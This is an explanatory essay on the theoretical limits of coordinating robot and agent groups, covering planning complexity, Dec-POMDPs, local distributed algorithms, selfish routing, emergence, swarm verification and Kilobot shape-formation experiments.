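The Tower of Hanoi puzzle, in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, takes little memory but a lot of time to solve. With 20 discs, a list of which peg each disc is on describes the state completely, but the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves, and each further disc roughly doubles that. Bylander's algorithm decides whether a plan exists without writing it down. It tries a state as the halfway point, checks whether a plan exists for each half, and splits the halves in the same way. For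 a million steps, it stores only about 20 halfway states at once, but it may have to try every possible state at every level of splitting.

Planning gets easier under tight restrictions. If no operator deletes a statement, every useful step adds one, so a plan never needs more steps than there are statements. Planning how to stack blocks, in a slightly modified form of the problem, takes only polynomial time, because a program can always put all the blocks on the table and then build the towers from the bottom up. That plan may be longer than necessary, and Bylander cites proofs that finding the shortest one is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem or proved that none exists.

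When routing a team of robots, a workable plan is also easier to find than the best one. In *Optimal Multi-Robot Path Planning on Graphs*, Yu and LaValle (2015) describe the problem of finding a workable plan as largely solved. If a workable plan exists on a network of two-way links, the number of moves needed grows no faster than the cube of the number of locations. Finding the best plan is NP-hard, whether the goal is to minimise the time of the last arrival, the sum of arrival times, the total distance or the longest single trip.

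The proof builds a road network out of a logic puzzle. The puzzle is to make each of a number of statements true or false so that every condition on a list holds. A condition holds if at least one of three statements has the value specified in that condition. For each statement, the network has a strip with two parallel lanes, and a robot must travel along one of them from left to right. Its choice of lane stands for "true" or "false" and leaves the other lane free. For each condition, another robot must travel from right to left through one of three lanes, one for each statement that could satisfy the condition. All the robots can arrive at the earliest possible time only if every right-to-left robot finds a lane without oncoming traffic, which is possible only if the puzzle has a solution. With 40 statements, there are about a trillion ways to choose the lanes.

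The difficulty comes from robots that use the same paths in opposite directions, as A and C did in row 4. If any robot may go to any goal, two robots about to meet can exchange goals and turn back, and Yu and LaValle report that a planner can then find the fastest plan in polynomial time. The problem is NP-hard again with two teams if robots can exchange goals only within their own team. *Goal Staying Makes Sum-of-Costs Anonymous Multi-Agent Path Finding NP-Hard* (2026) reports that the problem is NP-hard even for a single team when robots have to stay at their goals and the planner minimises the sum of their costs.

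In *Intractability of Optimal Multi-Robot Path Planning on Planar Graphs*, Yu (2015) suggests adding highways and elevated crossings so that robots meet head-on less often. Making every path one-way would go too far, since *On the Computational Complexity of Multi-Agent Pathfinding on Directed Graphs* (2019) shows that on one-way networks even deciding whether a workable plan exists can be NP-hard.

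These are worst-case results. They rule out an algorithm that is fast and optimal on every instance, assuming that NP-hard problems are intractable, but a real warehouse may never produce the hard instances. A regular floor plan does not guarantee easy instances, because Geft and Halperin proved in *Refined Hardness of Distance-Optimal Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2022) that minimising distance stays NP-hard on flat grids with several empty cells. A warehouse can also accept a plan that is slightly longer than optimal. Yu and LaValle found optimal or near-optimal plans for hundreds of robots, and according to *Goal-Branching LaCAM* (2026), planners that compute one step at a time handle thousands, although they sometimes miss a solution that exists.

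Somebody also has to decide what "best" means before any planner can start, because the plan that finishes soonest can differ from the one with the lowest total arrival time. In one of Yu and LaValle's examples, three robots have to go round a loop in the same direction. For one choice of distances, the last robot arrives at step 13 if they go clockwise and at step 16 if they go anticlockwise, but the arrival times add up to 27 clockwise and 24 anticlockwise.

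### The cost of designing local rules

A central controller with full information faces a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step it observes the exact state, picks an action for every robot and collects a reward, and the state then changes with known probabilities. Finding the best policy takes polynomial time in the number of states, but ten robots have at least 6 × 10<sup>19</sup> states, so the problem is still impractical to solve. Results on MDPs are stated relative to the size of a table of every state, whereas Bylander measured difficulty relative to a short description of the problem.

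When the agents see different things, the problem becomes a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It consists of:

- a set of states S, one of which is the starting state;
- a set of actions A<sub>i</sub> for each agent i;
- the probability P of each next state, given the present state and all the agents' actions;
- a reward R that the whole team shares;
- a set of observations Ω<sub>i</sub> for each agent, and the probability O of each combination of observations;
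- a horizon T, the number of steps.

A local policy gives an agent an action for every possible sequence of its own observations. The problem is to find the local policies, one per agent, that maximize the team's expected total reward.

In a small example, robots A and B stand at opposite ends of an aisle that has room for one. Each has a 1/2 chance, independently, of having an order to fetch an item there, and sees only its own order. The team scores 1 if exactly one robot enters and that robot has an order, and 0 otherwise. A planner that sees both orders averages 3/4, the probability that there is at least one order. If both robots follow the rule "enter if you have an order", they average 1/2, because they block each other when both have one. They also average 1/2 if A follows that rule and B always stays out, and no pair of local rules does better. The planner does better because it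 knows both orders, and A could close the gap by sending B one bit to indicate whether it has an order.

In a larger case, even finding the best pair of rules is a problem. If an agent makes one of two observations before each action and chooses between two actions, it has 14 possible histories over three steps and therefore 2<sup>14</sup>, or 16,384, possible policies. Over ten steps, the number of policies has 616 digits.

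A single agent with a partial view has just as many policies, but it can condense its history into a belief, which is a probability for each state of the world, and plan from that. Finding its best policy is PSPACE-complete. With two agents, a belief about the world is not enough, because A's best action also depends on what B will do. B's action depends on observations that A cannot see and on B's policy, which the designer has not yet chosen. The designer therefore has to work out both policies together.

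Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2002) that this problem is NEXP-complete even for two agents. NEXP contains problems whose solutions can be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. Theorists have proved that NEXP-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, but they only believe this about NP-hard problems. The result holds even when the two agents' combined observations reveal the whole state, so the difficulty comes from splitting the information between them rather than from hiding it.

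A simpler proof, which Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman published in 2000 under the same title, uses a tiling game. The game has a floor of, say, 1,024 by 1,024 squares and a set of patterned tiles, with rules about which tiles may lie side by side and which one goes in the corner. Two squares are picked at random, and each agent learns the position of one and names a tile for it. The team loses a point if both agents have the same square but name different tiles, if their squares are adjacent and the tiles aren't allowed side by side, or if the corner gets the wrong tile.

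A planner that sees both squares only has to choose two tiles that fit each other. Two agents that cannot communicate can be sure of winning only if both have memorised the same correct tiling of all 1,048,576 squares. The game itself has a short description and takes only 40 steps to give the agents their positions bit by bit, so the best local rule can be far longer than the description of the problem it solves.

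Whoever designs the rules has to do this computation. An Argentine ant following its rule computes almost nothing when it compares the scent on its left and right. Bernstein and colleagues' theorem applies to a designer who wants the best possible rules for any task, as with the warehouse robots whose rules a compiler produces in advance.

Neither natural selection nor engineers meet that demand. Selection keeps whichever variant does better than its rivals, and engineers look for tasks whose structure makes them easier to solve. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) found classes of tasks that an algorithm can solve optimally in polynomial time. They also found that letting agents communicate, directly or through their surroundings, can improve the agents' results but did not lower the worst-case complexity of any class they studied.

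Another useful structure is symmetry. In *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs*, Karabulut and Braun (2026) count how many agents follow each policy instead of recording which agent follows which. If 100 agents each use one of three policies, there are about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> ways to assign policies to agents but only 5,151 possible sets of counts. This works only when agents are interchangeable, as ants of one caste roughly are.

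Where no such structure exists, designers can settle for a local optimum, in which no agent could improve the result by changing its policy alone. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2026) gives each agent a limited memory and improves one agent's policy at a time while holding the others fixed. This takes polynomial time but can stop at a poor local optimum. In the paper's example, two agents earn 2 if both choose action a, 6 if both choose b, and −10 if they differ. If each starts out choosing a 90% of the time, an agent can expect 0.8 from a and −8.4 from b, so both settle on a and earn 2 instead of 6. This resembles the ants' lock-in on the long branch, except that it happens while the designer is still computing the rules. The paper's method reduces the problem by giving high rewards extra weight early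 in the search, and it came close to the best known results on several standard test problems.

### What agents can learn from their neighbours

Even unlimited design time would not help with a task that needs information from too far away. Nathan Linial studied this limit in *Locality in distributed graph algorithms* (1992). In his model, agents sit at the nodes of a network and exchange messages with their neighbours in rounds. Messages can be any length, and each agent can compute without a time limit. Even so, an agent's decision after t rounds can depend only on what lies within t links of it, as *Distributed Computing in the Asynchronous LOCAL model* (2019) explains.

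Suppose that robots parked in a long row have to charge in two shifts, and neighbours must never charge at the same time. The shifts then have to alternate along the row. Take two robots so far apart that neither knows anything about the middle of the row. They belong in the same shift if the number of robots between them is odd, and in different shifts if it is even. Adding one robot in the middle changes which is right but doesn't change anything either of them knows, so any rule they use to choose their shifts must fail in one of the two cases. *Descriptive combinatorics and distributed algorithms* (2022) gives the general result that the number of communication rounds has to grow in proportion to the length of the row.

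A third shift changes this almost completely, because a robot can now resolve a clash with its neighbours without disrupting the rest of the row. Linial proved that robots in a ring need at least half of log\* n rounds, less a constant, and an earlier algorithm by Cole and Vishkin comes within a constant of that. Log\* n is the number of times the logarithm of n must be taken before the result is 1 or less. With logarithms to base 2, 65,536 becomes 16, then 4, 2 and 1, so its log\* is 4. A ring of 2<sup>65,536</sup> robots, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, has a log\* of 5. Loosening the task slightly can therefore help local coordination more than improving the rule. The robots need distinct serial numbers or random choices, since identical robots in identical surroundings would all pick the same shift.

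In *What Can Be Computed Locally?* (1995), Moni Naor and Larry Stockmeyer distinguished checking a solution from finding one. Robots can easily check a two-shift schedule locally, because each can notice a clash by looking at its neighbours, but they cannot find such a schedule locally. Naor and Stockmeyer also proved that no general procedure can tell, for every task whose solutions can be checked locally, whether agents that see only a fixed distance could do it.

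Later work sorted many of these tasks by difficulty. *Locality of not-so-weak coloring* (2019) describes a gap in networks where each node has a limited number of neighbours. If the nodes make no random choices, a locally checkable task takes either at most about log\* n rounds or at least about log n, where n is the number of nodes. For a million agents, ignoring constants, that is roughly 5 rounds versus roughly 20.

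A single piece of global information can also speed up a local task. *Is a LOCAL algorithm computable?* (Cruciani, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes an artificial task that takes about log n rounds if every agent knows some upper limit on n, the number of agents in the network, even an absurdly high one. If the agents know no such limit, the task takes at least about the square root of n rounds, or about 1,000 rounds for a million agents.

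A group can always fall back on central planning, in which one agent collects all the information, computes the answer and sends it out. *Distributed algorithms for fractional coloring* (2020) counts this as taking as many rounds as the network's diameter, the greatest distance between any two nodes. The warehouse grid has a diameter of 18, so a local method saves communication time there only if it finishes in fewer than 18 rounds.

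### Agents with their own goals

All the agents so far have wanted the same thing. In 1920, the British economist Arthur Pigou described a case in which agents want different things. Two roads connect the same two towns. The wide road always takes an hour. The narrow one takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it, so it is never slower than the wide one. Every driver therefore takes the narrow road, and the average journey takes an hour.

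If a planner sends a fraction x along the narrow road, the average time is

x · x + (1 − x) · 1

which is lowest when x is one half. Half the drivers then take half an hour and half take an hour, an average of 3/4. The drivers know both travel times exactly, so the extra quarter of an hour comes entirely from their goals. Each one ignores the delay that it causes the others.

In traffic problems like this one, computer scientists define the price of anarchy as the average travel time when drivers choose selfishly, divided by the lowest possible average. Here it is 1 divided by 3/4, or 4/3. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in *How Bad Is Selfish Routing?* (2002) that it never exceeds 4/3 on any network where the travel time on each road rises in a straight line with traffic. Real roads often stay fast until they are nearly full and then jam, which can make the ratio higher. If the narrow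 road takes x<sup>10</sup> hours, the best average is about 0.28 hours while selfish drivers still take 1, a ratio of about 3.5, and with steeper curves there is no upper limit. The theorem applies to traffic that has settled, meaning no driver can gain by switching routes, and does not cover how long settling takes.

Designers who can choose what their agents want have a repair. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (2001), proposed rewarding each agent for the difference it makes:

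D<sub>i</sub> = G(all) − G(all without i)

G measures how well the whole group does. Suppose G is minus the total travel time of ten drivers. The narrow road takes k/10 hours when k of them use it, and the wide road always takes one hour. If all ten take the narrow road, they spend ten hours in total. With five on each road, the total is 5 × 0.5 + 5 × 1, or 7.5 hours. If one of the five on the narrow road were removed, the other four would take 0.4 hours each and the total would fall to 6.6. That driver's reward is the difference in G, −0.9, which reflects half an hour of the driver's own time and a tenth of an hour of delay for each of the other four. A driver on the wide road has a reward of −1, so drivers on the narrow road would do worse by switching. A driver who switched from the wide road to the narrow one would also do worse, with a reward of −1.1, so the group stays at the optimum.

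This works because the second term in D<sub>i</sub> does not depend on what agent i does, so any change of action that raises D<sub>i</sub> raises G by the same amount. Difference rewards also make learning easier. If 100 agents each add or subtract 1 at random, the shared total typically varies by about 10, and an agent can hardly detect the effect of its own choice. The agent's difference reward in this example contains only its own contribution.

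But someone has to define G and calculate or estimate what would have happened without each agent, which requires a model of the whole group. The agents can then act locally, though their rewards come from a component that holds the system-level task. Difference rewards also don't fix lock-in. In Sinha and colleagues' example, both agents already want the same total, and neither can gain by switching away from action a on its own. Nobody can simply assign new goals to drivers or to software that works for competing companies. Pigou's remedy was a tax that makes drivers pay for the delay they cause.

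### Can a planner know enough?

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Friedrich Hayek raised an objection to central planning that would hold even with unlimited computing power. He argued that no one has all the relevant facts, though if a planner did, only a problem of logic would remain. One person knows that a machine is standing idle, another that a ship is about to sail half empty, and such facts change before anyone can collect them. Hayek thought that prices solve this problem without anyone having to collect the facts. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and people all over the world use less of it without knowing whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal.

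The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in *The Computer and the Market* (1967) that a computer could now solve a market's equations in less than a second. Cheap sensors and networks have since strengthened his case. Identifying one of 100 cells takes seven bits, so ten robots can report their positions with 70 bits per tick. Hayek's argument barely applies to a planner that needs only such facts.

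The case for deciding locally is stronger when people cannot communicate what they know, or have a reason not to. A supplier may exaggerate its costs, and an experienced packer may be unable to explain why one shelf is quicker to unload than another. Faster computers do little to solve either problem. They also help the people on the spot, whose decisions may then become more complicated and harder for a planner to keep up with.

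Hayek's alternative is also limited, because prices coordinate people only as far as they include the costs people impose on one another. Pigou's narrow road has no price, so even drivers with perfect local knowledge crowd onto it. The case for central planning is therefore strongest where facts are easy to report and agents affect one another in ways that no price or local signal captures. Warehouse traffic meets both conditions unusually well, but the facts about a national economy are hard to report.

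### Can stored reactions replace plans?

Roboticists had a related argument about whether a single machine needs a model of its surroundings. Shakey, the robot that STRIPS controlled, worked in rooms its engineers had prepared for it. Rodney Brooks of MIT argued in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) that robots should keep no central model and should instead look at the world again whenever necessary. He built robots in layers. One layer steers the robot away from obstacles, another makes it wander, and a third sends it toward distant places. Each layer connects sensors directly to motors, and no component plans for the whole robot. One of these robots was meant to roam offices and collect empty drink cans.

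David Kirsh answered in *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?* (1991). He accepted that a creature can get surprisingly far this way, as long as what it senses now tells it what to do next, but argued that some tasks depend on things that are absent, such as a future danger, or on predicting what other agents will do. The tile game is an extreme case of needing to predict other agents. Brooks had working robots as evidence, while Kirsh's argument rested on tasks they did not attempt, so neither could refute the other by pointing to the existing robots.

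A second exchange was about the size of plans. In 1987, Marcel Schoppers proposed "universal plans", which specify in advance a reaction to every situation a robot might meet. Matthew Ginsberg objected in *Universal Planning: An (Almost) Universally Bad Idea* (1989) that the number of situations grows exponentially with the number of sensors. A robot with 50 yes-or-no sensors can face about 10<sup>15</sup> situations, and most ways of assigning a reaction to each have no short description.

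David Chapman replied the same year in *Penguins Can Make Cake*. Ginsberg had said that such a system could not handle a block-stacking problem in which the robot has to spell "fruitcake". Chapman's program Blockhead solved it with a modest set of reactions. It used visual markers to track the few blocks that mattered at each moment, so it did not need to store an answer for every arrangement of blocks.

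Both were right, but about different tasks. Ginsberg's count applies to arbitrary assignments of reactions, while stacking blocks is one of the regular tasks for which Bylander later found a fast general method. Bylander's hardness results hold whether a planner works everything out in advance or reacts as it goes, so stored reactions cannot make a hard task easy and only move the work to whoever writes them.

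Splitting a group into local agents is one way to limit the number of reactions. A warehouse robot that senses only whether each of four neighbouring cells is empty, holds a robot or holds a parcel needs a table of 81 entries, one for each situation it can encounter. A single table for all ten robots would need 6 × 10<sup>19</sup> entries, even if the parcels never moved. The small table fits on any chip, but it has the same entry for a robot in a free aisle as for one entering an aisle that is jammed five cells ahead.

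## What theory says about predicting and checking group behaviour

An engineer can read the warehouse robot's table of 81 reactions in a few minutes and still not know where ten such robots will be an hour later. Before switching them on, the engineer might want to work out from the rules what will happen, prove that nothing bad can happen however many robots there are, or see what the group will do just by reading the instructions. A system can allow one of these without the others.

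### Outcomes that only a simulation gives

The agents in the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life are even simpler than the robots. They are cells on an endless grid, each either alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three are. A row of three living cells alternates between a row and a column forever, which is easy to work out on paper. The R pentomino, a pattern of five living cells, is much harder to work out. It grows, throws off small patterns that travel across the grid, and settles down only after 1,103 steps.

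*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) used this pattern to illustrate a modest kind of emergence. A state of the whole system is weakly emergent if it follows from the local rules and the outside conditions, including the starting position, but can be derived only by simulating the system. The rule for single cells produces everything that happens, and the outcome is predictable in principle, but predicting it takes about as many steps as the system itself takes.

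Bedau argues that this is a fact about the system rather than a result of the limits of our knowledge. A proof about the Game of Life as a whole supports this view. Conway showed that patterns of cells can act as the parts of a computer that can run any program. An algorithm that could determine for every starting pattern whether it ever settles could therefore determine for every program whether it ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

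The case is weaker for a single pattern. Turing's theorem rules out a method that works for every pattern, but not a shortcut that works for the R pentomino, and Bedau acknowledges knowing of no proof that rules one out. The claim that there is no such shortcut rests on nobody having found one. Simulation alone can't establish the pattern's final behaviour either, because no number of steps can show that nothing new will happen afterwards. Someone also has to look at the pieces left at step 1,103 and work out that each will stay still, repeat itself or fly off without hitting anything.

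Berenstain's *Strengthening Weak Emergence* adds a second condition, that the state of the whole must have a shorter description than a list of all its parts. This rules out a random-looking jumble of cells, which may be as hard to derive as a flock but has no pattern to call emergent.

How hard it is to predict a system also depends on how much detail the prediction needs. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, examined the 256 simplest rules for a row of cells, in which each cell reacts only to itself and its two neighbours. Under rule 146, a cell is on at the next step if it and both neighbours are on now, or if it is off and exactly one neighbour is on. The resulting pattern looks random, but any solid run of "on" cells loses one cell at each end per step, and runs of three or more form only when longer runs shrink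 this way. A run of 15 therefore shrinks to 9 in three steps, whatever the cells around it are doing.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarser descriptions for 240 of the 256 rules, although some are of little use. For example, the simplest one for Rule 110, which can run any program, like the Game of Life, predicts only that one five-cell pattern never appears after the start. A coarse prediction is more useful for the ants on a bridge with two equal branches, where knowing the choice rule is enough to predict that nearly all of them will end up on one branch, but not which one. The review *Emergence* (2025) describes the ideal case, called informational closure, in which predicting the whole requires no further information about the parts. Fluid dynamics, which ignores single molecules, is an example.

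*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) connects these shortcuts to the observer's computing power. An observer with enough of it can run the rule and doesn't need to learn anything else. One with less has to learn about larger patterns, such as the gliders that move across the Game of Life's grid, and what happens when they collide. The patterns worth knowing therefore depend partly on the observer, even though the Game of Life's lack of a general method is a fact about the system.

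Having to run a simulation is hardly a problem for ten warehouse robots. An engineer can simulate 1,000 mornings overnight and count how many end in a jam, much as Bedau suggests measuring how often random patterns produce gliders. If none do, the true rate is probably below about 0.3%. This estimate assumes that the simulated mornings resemble real ones, and it may not hold for eleven robots.

### A flock that is certain to settle

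A simulation also has to stop at some point, and a proof that a group eventually settles may not establish how long that takes. In *The Convergence of Bird Flocking*, Chazelle (2009) worked out how long settling can take in a standard model that keeps only one of the three Boids rules, matching the average velocity of nearby birds. Earlier proofs had shown that such birds end up in one or more flocks, each with its own speed and heading, but gave no time limit.

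Chazelle found that the birds' headings are practically fixed after at most about n<sup>n³</sup> steps, where n is the number of birds and constants are left out. For ten birds, that is a 1 followed by 1,000 zeros. The network of which birds are within range of each other can keep changing for much longer, up to a "tower of twos" (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on) whose height grows with the logarithm of n. A tower of height four equals 65,536, and one of height five equals 2<sup>65,536</sup>. Such towers are the reverse of log\* in the previous section.

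This limit is close to the best possible because some starting positions take that long. Chazelle proves this for large groups. If the formula also held for 64 birds, they would take more than 2<sup>65,536</sup> steps in the worst case.

Chazelle (2014), in *How Many Bits Can a Flock of Birds Compute?*, explains the delay with railway cars that lock together when they collide and then average their speeds. Suppose that cars a and b are already joined, with a moving right at 0.4 units per step and b moving left at 0.2. They soon travel right together at 0.1, apart from a wobble that shrinks to a third of its size at each step. After ten steps they hit car c, which is moving left at 0.3. Car b now has two neighbours and counts double in the average, which is

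(0.1 + 2 × 0.1 − 0.3) / 4 = 0

Only what is left of the wobble keeps the train moving, and it takes about 787,000 steps to travel one unit. If all three cars start at half the speed, so that the collision comes after 20 steps, the train takes about 93 billion steps per unit. Flocks can produce long delays in the same way, because two flocks on nearly parallel courses take a long time to meet, and each merger can make the next pair of courses far closer to parallel.

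A guarantee that a group will converge is therefore of little use without a time limit. A group that has "settled" here can also be several flocks going different ways. Small details of the rule matter too. Chazelle had to add a rule that two birds stay linked if the distance between them barely changes, because without it some groups switch forever between one flock and two.

However, the astronomical delays occur only from carefully arranged starting positions, and Chazelle points out that the bounds cannot be used to draw conclusions about real birds. The model tolerates random disturbances that die away, but the effect of constant noise was an open problem in 2014. An engineer using a flocking rule would learn more from a time limit that holds for most starting positions than from the guarantee or the worst case.

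### Proving something for every group size

Model checking is a stricter test than simulation because a program explores every state that a system can reach and reports whether any of them breaks a given requirement. The number of states grows so fast with the number of robots that checking them all soon becomes impractical. *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2015) reports that checking one swarm rule took 1 second for one robot, 15 for three and 197 for five, and that the program ran out of time with seven. Swarm designers often don't know the number of robots anyway, because some break down and others join.

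Parameterised verification aims to prove a property for any number of agents. Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen showed in 1986 that no algorithm can do this for every system. A row of simple agents can act as a computer's memory, with each agent storing one symbol. A program that stops uses a limited amount of memory, so it will stop in any row that is long enough. Proving that no row ever reaches the "stopped" state therefore requires proving that the program never stops, and Turing showed that no algorithm can do this for every program.

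According to *Finding Cut-Offs in Leaderless Rendez-Vous Protocols is Easy* (2020), algorithms can answer many of these questions if the agents are indistinguishable and interact only in pairs. But small changes to the question can hugely affect the computing time. An algorithm can check in polynomial time whether a group of some size could ever have at least one agent in a given state, such as "battery empty". Checking whether it could ever have exactly one agent in that state takes longer, in the worst case, than any tower of exponentials of fixed height.

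Kouvaros and Lomuscio's method tracks a few robots individually and replaces the others with a list of the states that at least one of them is in. The list's maximum length doesn't depend on the number of robots. If a property holds for this simplified swarm, it holds for every real one. If it fails, the simplification may have caused the failure, so the method looks for a cutoff, a group size c such that every larger swarm gives the same answer as a swarm of c robots. It then only has to check sizes up to c. Some systems have no cutoff, in which case the search may never end.

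Kouvaros and Lomuscio applied the method to the alpha algorithm, a rule meant to keep robots together. A robot that loses contact with the others turns round, and when it regains contact it sets off in a random direction. In the model, the robots all start in the same cell of a five-by-five grid whose edges wrap round. The question was whether every robot is sure to keep regaining contact. The cutoff was three, and a swarm of three can fail to do this, so every larger swarm can fail too.

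In the failing case, two robots go east and one goes west. After one step, the lone robot is out of range, so it turns round and follows the others. Because all three move at the same speed, it stays two cells behind them forever.

The proof shows that this can happen but not how often. If each of three robots picks one of four directions at random, they split in this way in 12 cases out of 64. With ten robots, the chance that nine go one way and the tenth goes the opposite way is only about 1 in 26,000, although other splits may cause trouble too. A designer would usually want the probability. However, Lomuscio and Pirovano note in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Systems* that the general problem is undecidable for probabilistic swarms as well, and their procedure settles only some cases.

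Some useful properties appear only in large groups. In *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio therefore look for a group size above which a property always holds or always fails, and their procedure always finds one for the class of swarms they consider. The robots in these swarms move on a finite grid and can sense which actions their neighbours take, but not how many neighbours take each action, so beyond a certain number extra robots make no difference. For the Beta algorithm, a rule for gathering robots, that number was 16. No swarm of that size or larger in the model is certain to form a lasting cluster, which simulations of small swarms could not have established.

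Other work focuses on particular requirements. *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) is about proving that a system cannot reach an unsafe state, however many agents it has. Kouvaros and Lomuscio, in *Formal Verification of Opinion Formation in Swarms*, check rules that swarms use to reach consensus.

### Patterns that agents can check for themselves

Designers often start with the result they want and look for a local rule that produces it. In *Automated Global-to-Local Programming in 1-D Spatial Multi-Agent Systems*, Yamins and Nagpal (2008) worked out when this is possible for a row of identical agents. Each agent has a fixed number of possible states and sees a fixed distance to either side. The rule must produce the intended pattern from any starting state, whatever order the agents act in.

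They proved that a pattern must be locally checkable, which means that the agents can recognise a finished pattern by each looking only at its own surroundings. This is because the agents have to stop when the pattern is complete, so each agent must then have a view for which the rule is to stay as it is. If every agent in a wrong arrangement also has such a view, the agents will stop there too.

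Suppose robots in a row have to switch on every fourth lamp, in the pattern 1000 1000 1000. A robot that sees only one neighbour on each side sometimes sees three dark lamps in the finished pattern, so it has to accept that view and would also accept a dark stretch of any length. Robots that see two neighbours on each side can check this pattern, because they can notice when a gap is too long or too short.

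Now suppose the left half of the row should be lit and the right half dark. With ten robots, the correct pattern is 11111 00000. With twelve, 1111111 00000 is wrong, because it has seven lit lamps and five dark ones. But if each robot sees only two neighbours on each side, every view in this row also occurs in the correct ten-robot row. Any rule that stops at the correct pattern for ten robots will therefore also stop at this wrong one for twelve. Seeing further doesn't help, because the same problem occurs in a longer row. A central planner can find the correct pattern just by counting the robots and dividing by two.

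For agents in a row, local checkability is also sufficient, because Yamins and Nagpal give a procedure that turns any locally checkable pattern into a rule for producing it. The rule extends a correct stretch from left to right. If the pattern allows choices, the agents may have to revise earlier ones. For example, if 22 robots must form some three-robot units (100) followed by some four-robot units (1000), they might first try units of four, which leaves two robots over at the right end. A signal then travels back and changes an earlier unit, and the robots try again until they have two units of three and four units of four.

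Such a search can take exponential time, although a faster version exists. Unlike the previous section's results on rounds of messages, Yamins and Nagpal's theorem sets no time limit, so information can travel the length of the row.

### A correct plan for the wrong warehouse

A finished plan is easier to check than any of these rules. A validation program starts from the model's description of the warehouse and steps through the plan. At each step it confirms that the action's preconditions hold and applies the action's effects, and at the end it confirms that the goal holds. To rule out collisions among ten robots over 18 ticks, it compares 45 pairs per tick, or 810 in total. A person can also read one robot's list of moves and see where it will go.

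But the validator compares the plan only with the model. Suppose the stock database numbers the warehouse columns from 0, the planner numbers them from 1, and nobody converts the numbers. Every parcel then appears on the planner's map one column to the left of its real position. Parcel P is at (4,4) but appears at (3,4), and parcel Q is at (9,6) but appears at (8,6). The planner sends robot A from (2,4) to (3,4) and robot B from (7,4) to (8,6), a total of four cells of travel, which is the least possible on this map.

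The validator finds no fault because, in the model, each robot is in the same cell as its parcel when it lifts the parcel, no two robots collide, and all ten parcels end up on the desk. In the actual building, provided that no parcels stand side by side, the ten robots fail to pick up any parcels and drive to the desk empty. If the planner updates its map from its own list of effects, it still records the job as finished.

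The map is wrong but consistent, because there are no parcels in column 1. A parcel there would have appeared in column 0, which does not exist, and a check of the map might then have caught the mistake.

The robots with local rules would have managed, because they head for parcels they can sense. They could still share a different error. For example, a shiny bin that looks like a parcel to one robot's sensor would look like one to all ten.

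Sharing a model changes how failures are distributed. Suppose ten robots carry one parcel each every morning, a map has a 1% chance of being wrong on any morning, and a robot with a wrong map loses its parcel. The robots lose an average of 0.1 parcels per morning whether they share one map or use ten independent ones. With independent maps, at least one robot fails on about 10% of mornings, but all ten fail together on only one morning in 10<sup>20</sup>. With a shared map, all ten fail together on 1% of mornings.

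A shared model also lets one robot's correction reach the others. If robot A weighs its load and reports it empty, the planner can stop all ten robots. If A then finds P in the next column, the planner can test whether the other parcels have shifted in the same way. This works only if someone has fitted the scale and specified how the planner should respond to an unexpected reading.

Proofs about local rules depend on their models too. Kouvaros and Lomuscio's model leaves out collision avoidance, for instance, so their result may not hold for robots that have it. But a proof for every group size covers every possible run in the model and still applies when another robot joins. A validated plan covers only one run, so the validator has to check each new plan the planner makes.

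The software in Kiva warehouses makes nearly every decision during the work, so engineers never have a complete plan to validate in advance. They would have to verify the planning program itself, for all the situations it might face. An orchestrator that instructs its workers in ordinary language is even harder to check, because its instructions don't list their preconditions and effects.

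## Experiments with robot teams and route-finding algorithms

Proofs about local rules usually leave out slipping wheels, dusty sensors and flat batteries. Radhika Nagpal, who worked out with Yamins which patterns a row of agents can produce, has also tested local rules on real robots. The best known are Kilobots, which are round, about three centimetres across, and move across a table by vibrating. A Kilobot can exchange infrared messages with others up to 10 cm away and estimate their distance from the signal strength, but it can't detect which direction a message came from.

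### A thousand robots with the same picture

In 2014, Michael Rubenstein, Alejandro Cornejo and Nagpal programmed 1,024 Kilobots to arrange themselves into shapes. The experimenters packed the robots together on a table and put four specially programmed seed robots beside them to mark where the shape should go. All the other robots ran one identical program, which worked in four steps:

- **Count.** The seeds broadcast a number, and each robot passes on a number one higher than the lowest it hears. Every robot thus learns roughly how many steps it is from the seeds, and by comparing numbers with its neighbours it can tell whether it is on the outside of the group.
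- **Travel.** Robots on the outside set off at random times, so that they don't all move at once, and follow the edge of the group until they reach the seeds.
- **Locate.** A robot that can hear at least three stationary robots with known positions works out its own.
- **Stop.** Once inside the shape, the robot keeps following the edge until it is about to leave the shape again, or until it is next to a stationary robot with the same number of steps. It then stays where it is.

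As an example of the third step, suppose a robot measures a distance of 5 to each of three neighbours at (0,0), (6,0) and (0,8). The first two distances leave two possible positions, (3,4) and (3,−4), and the third rules out (3,−4). The robot can then serve as a reference point for later arrivals.

The full swarm built two shapes, each in about 12 hours, without any help. In each of ten further runs, about 100 robots successfully built the same rectangle, although they packed together differently. Some shapes came out slightly warped because each robot measures its position from neighbours whose own position estimates are a little wrong, and these errors add up.

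The robots interacted only with their neighbours, but each of the 1,024 robots had a picture of the finished shape in its program, and therefore its own copy of the system-level task. They had no global model of the current situation, because none of them had information about how much of the shape already existed. Their coordinates also gave them information from far away. Yamins and Nagpal's agents, which have a fixed number of states, can't light exactly half of a row. A robot that has its coordinates and a picture of the right size can do so just by looking up whether it belongs in the lit half.

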